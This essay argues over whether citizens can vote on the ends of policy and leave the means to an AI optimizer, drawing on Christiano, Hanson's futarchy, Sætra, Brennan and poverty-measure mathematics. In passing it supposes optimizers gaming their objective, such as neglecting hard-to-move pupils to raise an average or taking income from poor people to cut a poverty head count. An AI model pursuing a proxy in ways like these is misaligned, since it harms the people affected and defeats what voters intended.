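# Can Citizens Choose the Ends and Leave the Means to a Machine? The Reply to the Depoliticization Charge

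## What the depoliticization charge says and what would answer it

Depoliticization is the removal of a question from political dispute, so that people come to see it as a technical matter or a settled fact instead of something to argue over and vote on. Political scientists mostly apply the word to governments, as when a minister hands control of interest rates to an independent central bank. Some writers propose that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should choose public policy, because such systems can take in more evidence than any cabinet. Critics object that government is largely about what to aim for, that people disagree about this, and that an optimizing system has to take its aim as given. This is the *depoliticization charge*. Defenders of AI government usually answer with the *ends–means reply*, which holds that citizens choose the goals democratically and the machine chooses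 only how to reach them.

The idea has supporters outside philosophy. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, reports a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans and more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 40 per cent among Americans and 31 per cent among the British. Respondents could support this without taking a view on who would set the machine's goals.

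### What it means to depoliticize a question

Spam filters are an everyday example. Somebody has to decide what counts as junk mail, and people disagree about cases such as charity appeals. In the earlier years of email, much of the filtering relied on shared blocklists such as Spamhaus and SpamCop, whose maintainers settled the criteria through public discussion. As spam grew into an industry, good filtering came to require behavioural data that only the largest mail providers held, and those providers now settle the criteria inside their own software. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace this history and find that inboxes improved substantially while the organized capacity to challenge the filtering rules collapsed. The argument over what counts as spam ended without a vote, because it no longer had anywhere to take place.

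The example does not show that good results require the loss of control. Gamba and colleagues leave that question open for spam, but their history of ad blocking suggests that good results are possible without that loss. uBlock Origin, a blocker that runs on community-maintained lists, stops a far wider range of advertising on Firefox than Google's Chrome stops under an industry standard. The charge of depoliticization concerns who can still dispute an answer, whether the answer is good or bad.

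In *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, Wood defines depoliticization as a narrowing of the boundaries of democratic politics and describes several ways it happens. Ministers may pass decisions to technocrats or arm's-length agencies. Politicians, journalists and interest groups may stop discussing an issue. Or people may present one course of action as inevitable, as when a government does so with austerity. One can happen without the others. A government can manage fertility treatment, one of Wood's examples, at arm's length while the public goes on arguing about it.

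Government ministers have also championed depoliticization, and the World Bank and the United Nations have promoted it as a way for developing countries to gain capacity and credibility with markets (Flinders and Buller 2006, *Depoliticisation*). Central bank independence is the familiar case. According to Baker (2023), in *Performing central bank independence*, scholars widely read it as a strategy for insulating policy from "the cut and thrust of politics". Central bankers tend to present their choices as following from their legal mandate, although, according to the chapter *Central Banks*, those choices matter a good deal and their effects on society are not neutral. So critics of AI government can't rely on the label alone and have to show that the public disagrees about the questions a machine would take over, and that the public would lose control over them.

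### An agreement that does not exist

The charge therefore contains two claims, and a person may accept one and reject the other. The first is that rule by AI assumes an agreement about ends that does not exist. The second is that it moves contested choices to where nobody can dispute them.

The classic formulation of the supposed agreement is in Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin observed that where people agree on ends, the only questions left concern means, and that these are technical questions which "experts or machines" can settle, as engineers or doctors settle theirs. But he did not think people agree on ends. He said that political theory thrives on discord and would hardly exist if people had never disagreed about the ends of life. Anyone who wants to hand government to a machine because machines are good at technical questions has to show that people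 do agree on ends, or find a substitute for that agreement.

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that uses AI to adjust its taxes continually to reduce economic inequality. Their thought experiment assumes a broad political consensus on that aim, which they admit is highly unlikely.

Rehak (2025) makes a current version of the charge in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, under the heading "Apolitical Optimization". He disputes the belief that AI can produce unideological solutions to problems such as world hunger or road safety, using three examples. First, a factory can use AI to monitor its machines' vibrations and replace parts before they fail. Hardly anyone disputes the goal or the method, so the engineers can go ahead. Second, a school system can use AI to improve learning. Everyone favours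 that goal, but if the method is to adapt each pupil's lessons using extensive data about behaviour, progress and social connections, people will disagree about privacy and the teacher's role. Third, a government can ask AI for better decisions, but people mean different and often contradictory things by "better", so even the goal is missing.

Rehak concludes that the belief in apolitical optimization is circular, because believers expect the machine to produce the agreement it needs before it can run. An optimizer cannot start until someone has defined what counts as an improvement and which courses of action are open to it. Defining those things for a whole society takes negotiation, which is itself political.

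This argument applies only to people who expect the machine to produce the agreement. Someone who wants citizens to settle the goal before using the machine accepts Rehak's order of events, and Rehak allows that AI can improve and optimize once people have worked out those details. His school example is a stronger objection to that position, because the citizens agree on the goal but still disagree about the method. The same is true of world hunger, which he also discusses. Nearly everyone wants to end it, but the possible measures include cancelling debts, changing international treaties and redistributing food, each of which would leave somebody worse off.

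### A place where nobody can dispute the choice

If citizens disagree and the machine acts anyway, somebody has chosen an answer for them. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Wichers argues that a system that optimizes must favour some values over others, whether or not its designers intended to, and that this choice is embedded in code written by unelected people. She writes that the losing side of an algorithm "has no standing", whereas the losers in a parliament keep their seats and may win next time.

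Her main example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers led by Michael Henry Tessler of Google DeepMind built to draft statements that a divided group can endorse. They tried it on more than 5,700 people discussing matters such as Brexit and immigration. Participants preferred its statements to those of human writers, and the groups moved closer together. Wichers objects that the designers made agreement the measure of success before anyone began to talk, and so decided for the participants whether democracy should aim at agreement. The example is limited as a picture of government, since the machine's statements bind nobody, but it does show how an objective can carry a political position that no participant chose. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls this danger "values laundering," which occurs when an AI system purports to resolve a value-laden tradeoff without human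 participation and so hides a moral choice behind apparent neutrality.

Wichers calls the problem categorical, meaning that no better objective would solve it. She is right that every objective favours something. But whether anyone can contest the objective depends on the institutions around the machine, and those can change. A parliament could debate the objective clause by clause and amend it every year. Publishing it would do less. Gamba and colleagues point out that transparency reveals how a system is configured now but often omits the rejected alternatives, so an objector must first show that anyone made a choice at all.

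### The reply and the terms it needs

According to the ends–means reply, citizens decide by a democratic procedure which goals their government should pursue, and the machine decides only how to reach them. Sætra (2020) relies on this reply in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* when he reserves society's direction and fundamental goals for human beings.

A defender of the reply has a good first answer to the complaint about missing agreement. Citizens only have to reach a decision, and elections and referendums let them do so all the time despite disagreement. Mökander and Schroeder assumed a consensus on inequality, but a majority would have been enough. They also offer an argument that optimization could open politics up, since an optimizer needs its ends stated in explicit, formal terms, which citizens can then inspect and debate. A party can promise fairness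 for years without defining it, but no one can write a program to pursue fairness without a definition.

Much then depends on what happens between the vote and the program, and describing that requires a few terms. Suppose a city votes for the sentence "The schools shall improve pupils' learning" and gives the job to an AI system. An *end* is a state of affairs that people seek, here better learning. A *means* is whatever someone does to bring it about, such as writing new lesson plans, making classes smaller or collecting data on pupils. The *mandate* is what the voters decided, in the words they voted on, which here is one short sentence. The *specification* is the full set of instructions the machine needs in order to act. Its central part is the *objective*, the measure by which the machine ranks possible outcomes, perhaps the average score in a yearly test. The specification also includes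 limits on what the machine may do, and rates at which it may give up some of one goal for more of another.

A *completion* is a choice that settles something the mandate left open, so that the machine can act. The voters said nothing about tests, so whoever picked the average score completed their mandate. Picking the scores of the weakest tenth of pupils would have completed it differently, and different children would have got the help.

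Leaving a gap in the specification is itself a way of completing it. Mökander and Schroeder observe that the kind of system they imagine, which learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, gives no weight to anything outside its goal function and explicit constraints. If the city's specification omits friendship or sleep, the machine will give up any amount of either to gain a point on the test. The omission sets the value of friendship in a school at zero, though no voter chose that value.

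### What would count as success

The reply succeeds if citizens or their accountable representatives either make every contested value choice that changes the outcome, or authorize someone else to make it and can revise the result.

Many completions fall outside this test. Whether the system updates its records at noon or at midnight is not a question of value. The public also loses nothing from a value choice that nobody contests, or one that leads to the same lessons whichever way it goes. The choice between the average and the weakest tenth falls within the test, because people will dispute it and children's schooling depends on it.

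The standard permits delegation, so the city could empower an education board to pick the test. It requires both authorization and the power to revise, because each is weak without the other. If citizens authorize a choice and can never withdraw it, the losers of one vote have lost for good, whereas democracy on Wichers's account lets people later challenge and revise what others decided. And a right to revise is of little use to people who never authorized the choice and do not know that anyone made it. Email users are in roughly this position with their spam filters.

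*Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits* (2020), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, presents a similar idea of democracy, in which major social conditions should result from collectively authorized procedures that give each affected person a fair opportunity for informed influence. Someone who values democracy only for its results will find this standard too strict. But that person should also accept a wise enough machine choosing the ends, and so doesn't need the ends–means reply. Others may object that human officials also fall short of the standard. That objection affects how bad a failure to meet the standard would be, but it doesn't change the standard itself.

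The city can escape the charge fully, partly or not at all. It escapes fully if the voters, their council, or someone whom either has empowered and can overrule decides how to measure learning, what limits to set on data collection, and how many music lessons may be lost. It escapes partly if citizens keep some of these choices and lose others. The number of choices they keep doesn't show how much a partial escape is worth, because a single choice, such as what to measure, may shape the schools more than a dozen others together. The city doesn't escape the charge if the machine or its builders make all the choices that decide the outcome, so that the same vote could have led to almost any kind of school.

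### Why grant the machine its skill

A rival objection to AI government is that machines are bad at politics. *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take over* (2023) argues that people are most capable, and differ most clearly from machines, in the strictly political part of politics, so both the hope and the fear of an AI takeover of democracy are exaggerated. If that were right, nobody would have reason to hand over even the choice of means. But the objection weakens as machines learn to do more. Lechterman makes this point against those who defend democracy by its results. They may object that present systems are biased or vulnerable to hacking, but once engineers had fixed such faults, these defenders would have to welcome rule by machines to be consistent.

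The depoliticization charge is supposed to hold even if a machine finds better means than any minister or civil servant. A fair test should therefore assume that it already does, as defenders of the ends–means reply also do. Mökander and Schroeder distinguish harms that arise because AI systems fail from harms that arise because they work "too well". Their example of failure is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending and that, according to one study, systematically overestimated the risk for African-American defendants. Audits and better software can help with such faults. But the tax system in their thought experiment does exactly what its makers intended, so an audit would find nothing to repair.

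The concession covers predicting effects and finding the policy that scores best on a given specification, but not knowing what the specification should contain. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, remark that there is no established science for choosing which goal function to optimize. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* draws the same boundary on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that value-laden tradeoffs need a democratic authority that technical systems, "no matter how capable", cannot supply.

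The concession also creates a difficulty for the defender. An inept optimizer told to raise the average score might fail and leave the weakest pupils much as they were, but a superb one will find whatever raises the average, including neglecting the pupils whose scores are hardest to move if that helps.

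## Where proposals draw the line between ends and means

In one sentence, the city's voters asked for better learning. Someone else had to add a measure, limits and *weights*, the rates of exchange between goals. Whether those choices were the voters' to make depends on where the line between ends and means falls. Three existing proposals draw that line in enough detail to check. In all three, citizens or their representatives choose the ends. One proposal leaves the means to human experts, one to betting markets and one to AI.

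### Why citizens should choose the aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, traces the problem to Plato, who thought that a state needs a division of labour in making decisions and that a democracy cannot have one. In the 1990s Christiano set out to show that it can, by finding a role that would keep citizens "in the driver's seat" and still leave them time for their jobs and families. He proposed that citizens choose the aims of their society, while legislators, officials and experts devise the means and pursue those aims faithfully.

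Christiano argues that citizens should choose the aims because people disagree about what justice requires, and each person judges it from limited experience and with a bias towards their own interests. If one group's judgement always prevailed, everybody else would have good reason to conclude that their interests counted for less. An equal vote lets people see that their society treats them as equals, even when they lose. Christiano uses this reasoning against the philosopher Richard Arneson, who suggested that an autocrat who brought about just outcomes would do enough for equality. The autocrat's subjects would still disagree about justice, and excluding them would imply that nobody had given their interests equal consideration. The same would be true if a machine chose people's ends, however wise the machine was.

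A panel of moral experts would not help. Christiano accepts that some people think better about values than others, and that each citizen may decide whom to listen to. But no publicly accepted standard identifies the better thinkers, so an official ranking would publicly favour some people's interests over others'. Questions about means are different, because economists and engineers have standards for judging their colleagues' work.

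Citizens' time is also limited. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, quotes Christiano's explanation that most citizens have the talent to understand law and economics, but the subjects are so complex that learning them well would be a second job.

### What counts as an aim

Christiano asks citizens to do more than pick a few broad goals. Their aims must be reasonably determinate and include the constraints that a society must respect while it pursues its goals. Citizens must also decide on "trade-off schedules" for cases where the aims conflict. Besides ranking learning above music, for example, they have to decide how many music lessons schools may drop for a given gain in learning, and whether the answer changes when few lessons are left.

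Christiano (2019) confirms this reading in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, where trade-offs count as aims. Citizens choose both the values and the trade-offs between them, and their choices must be definite enough to guide policy. These values include desirable outcomes and procedural values such as rights. Citizens may not choose values that conflict with the foundations of democracy, which on his view also support basic liberal rights.

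Christiano does not treat morally loaded means as a separate category, but his earlier definition of basic aims, which Ivanković quotes, covers most of them. He defines basic aims as "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values". People value a thing non-instrumentally when they care about it apart from its effects. If some parents in the city object to constant monitoring of pupils even when nobody misuses the data, they are defending privacy as a non-instrumental value, so on this definition the citizens decide how far the schools may monitor. Christiano's reason for trusting experts also supports this conclusion, because a data scientist has no publicly accepted expertise in what a child's privacy is worth.

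Methods nobody has thought of when the citizens choose are harder to deal with. Voters who have never heard of software that guesses pupils' moods from their faces cannot set a limit on it. By Christiano's standard their choice was not determinate enough, and the experts ought to ask them. But the experts will ask only if they notice that the new method raises a question of value, and they may see it only as a way to raise scores.

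Christiano does not expect ordinary voters to write trade-off schedules. As Ivanković describes the scheme, they choose between packages of aims that parties and civil society groups have prepared, much as consumers choose between products. A party that ignores its supporters' values endangers its own future. Choosing between packages makes the citizens' task manageable. But when a party turns "better schools" into a programme with priorities and limits, it is completing the mandate on the voters' behalf, and people who vote for its tax policy also get its school policy.

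### Keeping the experts faithful

A division of labour keeps citizens in control only if the experts actually pursue the citizens' aims. Christiano relies on four mechanisms for this, which Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, sets out:

- *Solidarity.* Citizens can trust experts who share their political aims and a similar background.
- *Overlapping understanding.* An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to voters. Each person understands enough of the previous one's work to notice some of the errors and dishonesty in it.
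- *Competition.* Experts with different political views look for evidence that their rivals have left out.
- *Sanctions.* Experts who prove incompetent or unfaithful lose credibility, political support or their posts.

Prijić-Samaržija generally supports the scheme, but she objected that these mechanisms could all work while citizens knew nothing about them, so citizens would be obeying decisions out of blind trust. Christiano changed his mind in response. He had resisted asking more of citizens because he thought they would need the experts' knowledge to check the experts. He now holds that citizens need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing their aims, and some way to respond when they lose it. The four mechanisms can supply that confidence without demanding much of citizens. If a party relies on science that the relevant researchers consider seriously deficient, those researchers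 have an incentive to say so, and "alarm bells go off". He claims only that citizens can conclude the advice isn't seriously deficient if no researchers raise the alarm, not that they can judge most disputes among experts.

Some of these mechanisms could also work for AI. A city could use competition by buying systems from rival firms and comparing their recommendations. Sanctions would work on the firms, which can lose contracts. Solidarity has no obvious counterpart, because an optimizer has no background or political loyalties to share. Overlapping understanding fails at the first link if nobody understands how the system reached its recommendation, although analysts could still compare its predictions with what happened. The machine's skill does not solve these problems, because the mechanisms exist partly to show that someone is using skill for the right purpose.

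### Betting on the means

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Hanson (2007) proposes *futarchy*, a form of government that would replace much of this apparatus with prices. His case assumes that democracies fail largely because they do not gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best general institutions known for gathering it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines both values and information, and that he wanted to change the information part and "leave the value part alone".

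Under futarchy, elected representatives define a formal measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact. Market speculators estimate which policies would raise it, and a proposed policy becomes law when market estimates clearly indicate that it would increase expected welfare.

The estimates come from bets that lapse if their condition isn't met. Suppose a legislature has defined a welfare index, and somebody proposes a law to make school classes smaller. In two separate markets, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay £1 for every point on the index ten years from now. Trades in one market stand only if the law passes, and trades in the other only if it fails. Trades that lapse are refunded. A trader in the first market can therefore ignore the chance that the law fails and think only about how the country would fare with it. If the asset costs £104 in the market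 for passage and £101 in the market for failure, traders expect the law to add about three points, and it passes if the legislature counts three points as a clear gain. Anyone who thinks £104 is too high can sell at that price, and will profit if the index turns out lower.

Hanson cites evidence that such markets forecast well. Betting markets beat major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on American presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales in six cases out of eight. He acknowledges that no study had directly compared markets with academic-style institutions. These forecasts could also be checked early and definitively, unlike a forecast of how a school law will affect national welfare. But futarchy is still a useful example here, because it would draw the same line between ends and means if an AI system or any other superb forecaster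 supplied the estimates.

This division leaves many decisions to the representatives. Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* suggests that the measure could start from gross domestic product and add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the state of the environment. To combine these in one number, representatives must give each a weight when they write the formula. Hanson's more detailed design also lets them count certain actions as good or bad in themselves, apart from their results. A legislature that objected to monitoring pupils could make the index fall whenever a school did it. This would not forbid monitoring, because a policy that included it could still raise the index if its other gains were large enough.

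Hanson says futarchy could lead to anything from extreme socialism to a state that does almost nothing, depending on what voters want and what speculators think would get it for them. This is true of the policies that might emerge, but only for voters whose values can go into an index. Representatives also don't write the whole index, because in the detailed design the laws that define welfare name agencies to further define parts of it. Agency officials who choose the questions for a happiness survey therefore help decide what the government should aim for.

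An unclear line between ends and means is a bigger problem for futarchy than for a system run by officials, because traders have influence in proportion to the money they risk. Hanson welcomes this, because people who know little either stay out or lose their money. But it would be an indefensible way to choose ends, for the reasons Christiano gives about equality. So a democrat can accept futarchy only if the representatives have put every contested value into the formula and left traders to bet on nothing but facts.

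### The magical decision box

In Sætra's defence of AI government, an AI system takes the place of the speculators. He argues from three premises: people should evaluate policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics; the society should implement the policies that come out best; and AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs. He concludes that AI should have the power to find and enact policy in those areas. Sætra doesn't claim that current systems are good enough, and says that his paper is void unless AI becomes good enough. He cites the AI Economist, a program that designed taxes in a simulation, as an early sign that this could happen.

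To separate the political questions from the technical ones, Sætra imagines a society that discovers a *magical decision box* of unknown origin. People give it information, constraints and goals, and it returns decisions. Rigorous tests show that it serves the chosen goals significantly better than human experts do, and have so far revealed no major errors. Nobody can work out how it reaches its decisions, even in retrospect. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

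He considers five objections. One is that computers should not make decisions affecting people's wellbeing, and he replies that this would rule out even brake assistance in cars. Another is that nobody can understand the decisions, and he answers that people can judge them by their results. To address the lack of anyone to hold responsible, he would make the producers or a human council answerable. The remaining objections are that people need full political participation to be satisfied, and that they will not accept a government in which they do not participate. He answers these with the ends–means reply, and adds that citizens might find it easier to join a debate about fundamental values than one about policy. Everyone would be equally free to take part in that debate and equally excluded from making policy.

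Sætra says people should use the box if God had made it, but human beings build AI systems, put some of their own values into them and often want to make a profit. He therefore requires mechanisms for supervision, and backup arrangements that let people intervene or reduce the system's role. He points out that many machine-learning models failed during the Covid-19 pandemic because they had learned from normal behaviour.

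He also keeps fundamental values under democratic human control, but his line is less clear than Christiano's or Hanson's because such values do not obviously include trade-offs. One of his examples is a system that sets speed limits to optimize the flow of traffic while minimizing casualties. These goals conflict because lower speeds reduce deaths but lengthen journeys, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for quicker travel. In an example about pandemic responses, he mentions a society's tolerance for risk "weighed against other factors, such as economic costs". The society would therefore choose the weight, but he doesn't explain how it would state its choice.

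Sætra acknowledges that technical issues are also political, which is why he calls the arrangement a technocracy. He defends it by its results, its safeguards and the say citizens keep over values, and he accepts that one version of it would narrow the scope of politics. His defence may succeed as a case for AI government, but it concedes part of the depoliticization charge, since the machine would decide some political questions. He also mentions a more radical arrangement and cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results fairer. Participants in such a project shape the specification, which is much more than naming the values it should serve.

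### Can voters judge values without judging means?

In *Values-Only Voting?*, a 2017 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that includes passages from his book *Against Democracy*, the philosopher Jason Brennan agrees with Christiano that voters know too little to choose policies. But he gives three reasons to doubt that restricting them to choosing values solves the problem.

Brennan begins with an analogy that favours Christiano. A yacht's owner need not know how to sail, because the owner can tell the captain where to go and dismiss a captain who doesn't get there. But it is harder for voters to see whether a government has served their aims than for the owner to see whether the yacht has reached Bermuda or Haiti. Suppose voters elect a Full Employment Party, and after four years unemployment has doubled. The party may have failed, or it may have done the best anyone could in terrible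 conditions. To know which, voters would need the social science they lack, or the ability to pick out the experts who have it. Brennan adds that voters who could sort good experts from bad would probably not need a values-only system.

Christiano answers the worry that voters cannot check the government by appealing to alarm bells. He also denies that relying on experts takes much expertise. Against sceptics about voters, including Brennan, he argues that people do no better on surveys about what is in their food, how their machines work or how tax law affects them than on surveys about politics, yet they manage reasonably well because they can depend on others who know. For him, what matters is whether a society produces reliable cues. This answers Brennan's point about choosing experts, since following a good cue is easier than assessing the experts one by one.

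An alarm only partly answers the story of the Full Employment Party. It might warn voters that the party's economics was disreputable, but it would not tell them that a respectable policy had been the second-best one available. A superb forecaster could tell them by estimating what unemployment would have been under another policy. Futarchy's paired markets produce estimates of this kind for every bill, but traders in the market for the option not taken get their money back, and nobody ever observes the outcome they were predicting. If an AI system made the estimate, voters would have to trust its assessment of its own performance, unless they had a rival system to consult.

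Brennan next objects that voters may be incompetent about values too, because they are biased and partisan and have little incentive to think carefully about questions of either fact or value. He adds that many students in introductory philosophy courses cannot grasp basic moral issues even when their grades depend on it. Christiano need not dispute any of this, because his own argument starts from the fact that people judge justice badly and in their own favour. Without a public test of moral competence, people's general unreliability gives nobody a right to choose for the rest and is a reason to share power equally.

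Christiano also offers evidence that governments tend to serve excluded groups much better once those groups can vote. He cites the historian Gavin Wright, who found that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 soon restored to Black Americans in the South, and to many poor whites, much of the schooling and other public resources they had lost when they were disenfranchised. This is strong evidence against the idea that poorly informed voters cannot use the vote to advance their own interests. It is weaker evidence for values-only voting, because those voters chose politicians who ran on policies as well as aims.

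The last objection is the most damaging because it challenges the distinction between ends and means. Brennan allows that people may be able to discuss the most abstract principles of justice without much social science. But voters in Christiano's scheme would have to choose between parties that put the environment first and parties that put economic growth first, and they cannot choose sensibly without knowing how much of one goal they would have to give up for the other. Christiano allows citizens to rethink their aims once they see what society is like after pursuing them, an idea close to John Dewey's thesis that people cannot judge an end apart from the means to it. But this helps only after the first choice, and someone drawing up a trade-off schedule needs to know the likely sacrifices beforehand.

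The assumption that the machine is good at finding means helps the defender here. Citizens could ask it how many jobs would be lost in making the air cleaner, or how many music lessons schools would have to cut to raise reading scores by a given amount, and then decide. They would have access to the information that Brennan says they lack, but they would still have to study it for every pair of aims that might conflict. That would use up some of the time that Christiano wanted to save them.

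### Narrow ends and wide ends

"Ends" may refer just to broad goals and values, or it may also include the limits and weights a machine needs before it can pursue them. The ends–means reply has problems on either reading.

Suppose the city reads it narrowly. Its voters declare that they value learning, fairness, privacy and a broad education, and hardly anyone votes against them. The machine, or whoever configures it, then decides whether fairness means raising the average or helping the weakest tenth, how much monitoring privacy allows, and how many music lessons a broad education needs. School board candidates would normally campaign on these questions. The voters have chosen the ends and left the means to the machine, as in the reply, but the city's disputes about its schools have been settled outside politics.

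The wide reading leaves the disputes to the public, and Christiano and Hanson both come close to adopting it. It also gives citizens much more to decide. To trade off five goals, they must set four exchange rates even if every rate stays constant, and Christiano's schedules let the rates change as one of the goods becomes scarce. Citizens must also set limits that cover methods nobody has proposed yet. A better optimizer makes this harder, because it will find effective methods that no education department would have thought of, and some of them will be objectionable in ways no one had reason to vote on.

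The reply was attractive because it asked little of citizens, but on the wide reading they must say how much they want each thing relative to the others and what they would refuse to do to get it. Parties can prepare packages of answers for them, and representatives can write the formula, but then other people are completing the mandate. Under the standard the reply has to meet, that is acceptable only if citizens have authorized those people and can revise their work.

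## Turning a vote into an objective a machine can pursue

However broadly citizens define their ends, they have to choose them by some procedure, and a vote settles only the question on the ballot. A machine needs a much fuller specification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the designers of a learning system write a *reward function*, which gives a value to every combination of a situation and an action. Other optimizers also need some way to rank the available policies.

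A yes-or-no vote has only two possible results. Three policies can be ranked in six ways, and ten policies in more than three million. A yes result therefore can't settle the ranking unless the sentence on the ballot contains a rule that produces it. Voters could approve such a rule, but people who agreed on the rest of the sentence might well disagree about the rule.

### Three ways to reduce poverty

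Suppose the city's voters approve the sentence "Reduce poverty as far as £100,000 a week allows". The poverty line is £100 a week, and the people below it are 10,000 who have £90 and 2,000 who have £50. Bringing either group up to the line would cost £100,000 a week, so the city can't afford to do both.

The machine needs a measure of poverty to compare plans. *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (1984), by the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke, introduced the standard measures for international comparisons. They grew out of Thorbecke's need to measure food poverty in Kenya, where he had advised on a development plan.

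The calculation starts with each poor person's shortfall as a share of the poverty line, which is 0.1 for someone on £90 and 0.5 for someone on £50. The analyst raises every share to a chosen power and adds up the results. If z is the line, y is a poor person's income and α is the power, the total is:

Σ ((z − y) / z)^α

The published measures also divide this by the whole population, but that doesn't affect the comparison because the population is the same under every plan. The table gives the totals for powers 0, 1 and 2 under three plans that each cost exactly £100,000 a week.

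| Plan | Power 0 | Power 1 | Power 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 12,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| A: raise the 10,000 to £100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| B: raise the 2,000 to £100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| C: raise everyone to £91.67 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 83.3 |

Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so power 0 counts poor people, and plan A wins. With power 1 the plans tie. With power 2 plan C wins, although it takes nobody out of poverty. Each plan reduces poverty on at least one standard measure, and the approved sentence doesn't specify which measure to use.

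### What the choice of power decides

People who disagree about the power disagree about what makes poverty bad. Someone who prefers power 0 may believe that nobody can live decently on less than £100, so what matters is reaching that amount. On that view, plan C spends a lot of money and leaves 12,000 people without a decent life. But the head count also stays the same if a person's income falls from £90 to £50, and many people would regard that as a serious loss.

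Power 1 treats a pound as equally valuable to anyone below the line. It suits someone who wants to reduce the total shortfall as much as possible, regardless of whose it is. Power 2 gives priority to the poorest. A person on £50 has five times the shortfall of a person on £90 and counts 25 times as much, and an extra pound given to the poorer person reduces measured poverty about five times as much. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, call the power a "poverty aversion" parameter and note that as it rises without limit, only the very poorest matter. They compare the measures to magnifying glasses with different sensitivities. A statistical office can publish all three figures and let readers argue about them, but an optimizer has to minimize one of them.

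The pattern in the table is general. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, prove that for every power below 1, the best use of a fixed budget is to give it to the people nearest the line. For every power above 1, the best use is to raise the poorest to a common income, as plan C does. At 1, all plans that give money only to poor people and lift nobody above the line do equally well. They conclude that policymakers must decide which measure they want to minimize before they can compare ways of spending the money. A better optimizer can't help with that decision, because whether it finds plan A or plan C depends on the power it is given.

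At power 1 the two plans tie, so the machine has no basis for choosing between helping 10,000 people slightly and helping 2,000 people a great deal. It still has to spend the money, and who gets it might then depend on something like the order in which the program lists the plans, even though nobody intended that order to matter.

A more elaborate measure doesn't necessarily help. The economist Amartya Sen criticized earlier measures for ignoring how income is distributed among the poor, and in 1976 he proposed one that gives more weight to people lower in the ranking. In large populations it equals the head count multiplied by a term that combines the average shortfall with inequality among the poor. But each of the city's plans leaves everyone who is still poor with the same income, so Sen's measure also produces a tie. In other cases, minimizing it can lead to surprising plans. In an example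 from Bourguignon and Fields, ten people are below a line of $20. One has 10 cents, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. With $10.10 to spend, Sen's measure falls further if 10 cents goes to lifting the richest of them to the line and nearly all the rest goes to the poorest than if either person gets everything.

Governments already have to make this choice. Britain's *Child Poverty Act 2010* set a head-count target of no more than 1.7 million children living in low-income households in the year from April 2010. The Centre for Social Justice, in *Child Poverty 2020* (2016), objected that this kind of target encourages governments to move people just over the poverty line, a practice known as "poverty plus a pound". The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an example in which a policymaker spends $400 of a $1,000 budget lifting two people over the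 line. The remaining $600 isn't enough to lift either of the other two, so under a head count the policymaker has no incentive to spend it.

Researchers at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) found the same conflict between two British benefit rules. One restricted some payments to a family's first two children, and the other capped a household's total benefits. Removing the two-child limit would lift large numbers of children out of poverty but do nothing for households already at the cap. Removing only the cap would lift only about 10,000 children out of poverty but help some of the poorest considerably. According to the IFS's *Response to government's Child Poverty Strategy* (2025), the government then published a strategy that aimed to reduce child poverty but set no numerical target. Without a target, a machine could not have optimized for that aim.

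The head count has a worse consequence if the machine may take money as well as give it. After carrying out plan A, the machine could take the whole £50 from 1,000 of the remaining poor and give it to the other 1,000. Only 1,000 people would then be poor, but they would have no income. Bourguignon and Fields rule out such transfers by assumption, noting that they could reduce the head count further, but the city's voters did not rule them out.

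### Majorities that contradict one another

The city could ask its voters more questions, including which power to use. Their answers would fill some of the gaps, but might be inconsistent with one another.

Suppose three voters in a city consider three proposals: to spend more on public services, to avoid any tax rise, and to balance the budget. If the city has nothing else to cut, it can carry out any two of these, but not all three.

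- Ana wants more spending and no tax rise, so she would let the city borrow.
- Ben wants more spending and a balanced budget, so he would raise taxes.
- Cleo wants no tax rise and a balanced budget, so she would give up the extra spending.

Each voter's views are consistent. But Ana and Ben want more spending, Ana and Cleo want no tax rise, and Ben and Cleo want a balanced budget. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and the city can't carry out all three.

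This is a case of the *discursive dilemma*, in which majority votes by people with consistent views produce an inconsistent set of decisions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When proposals are logically connected, no method that treats all voters alike and all proposals alike can guarantee a complete and consistent result for every set of consistent individual views. The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, order any two options only by how voters rank those two, and let no single voter dictate the outcome.

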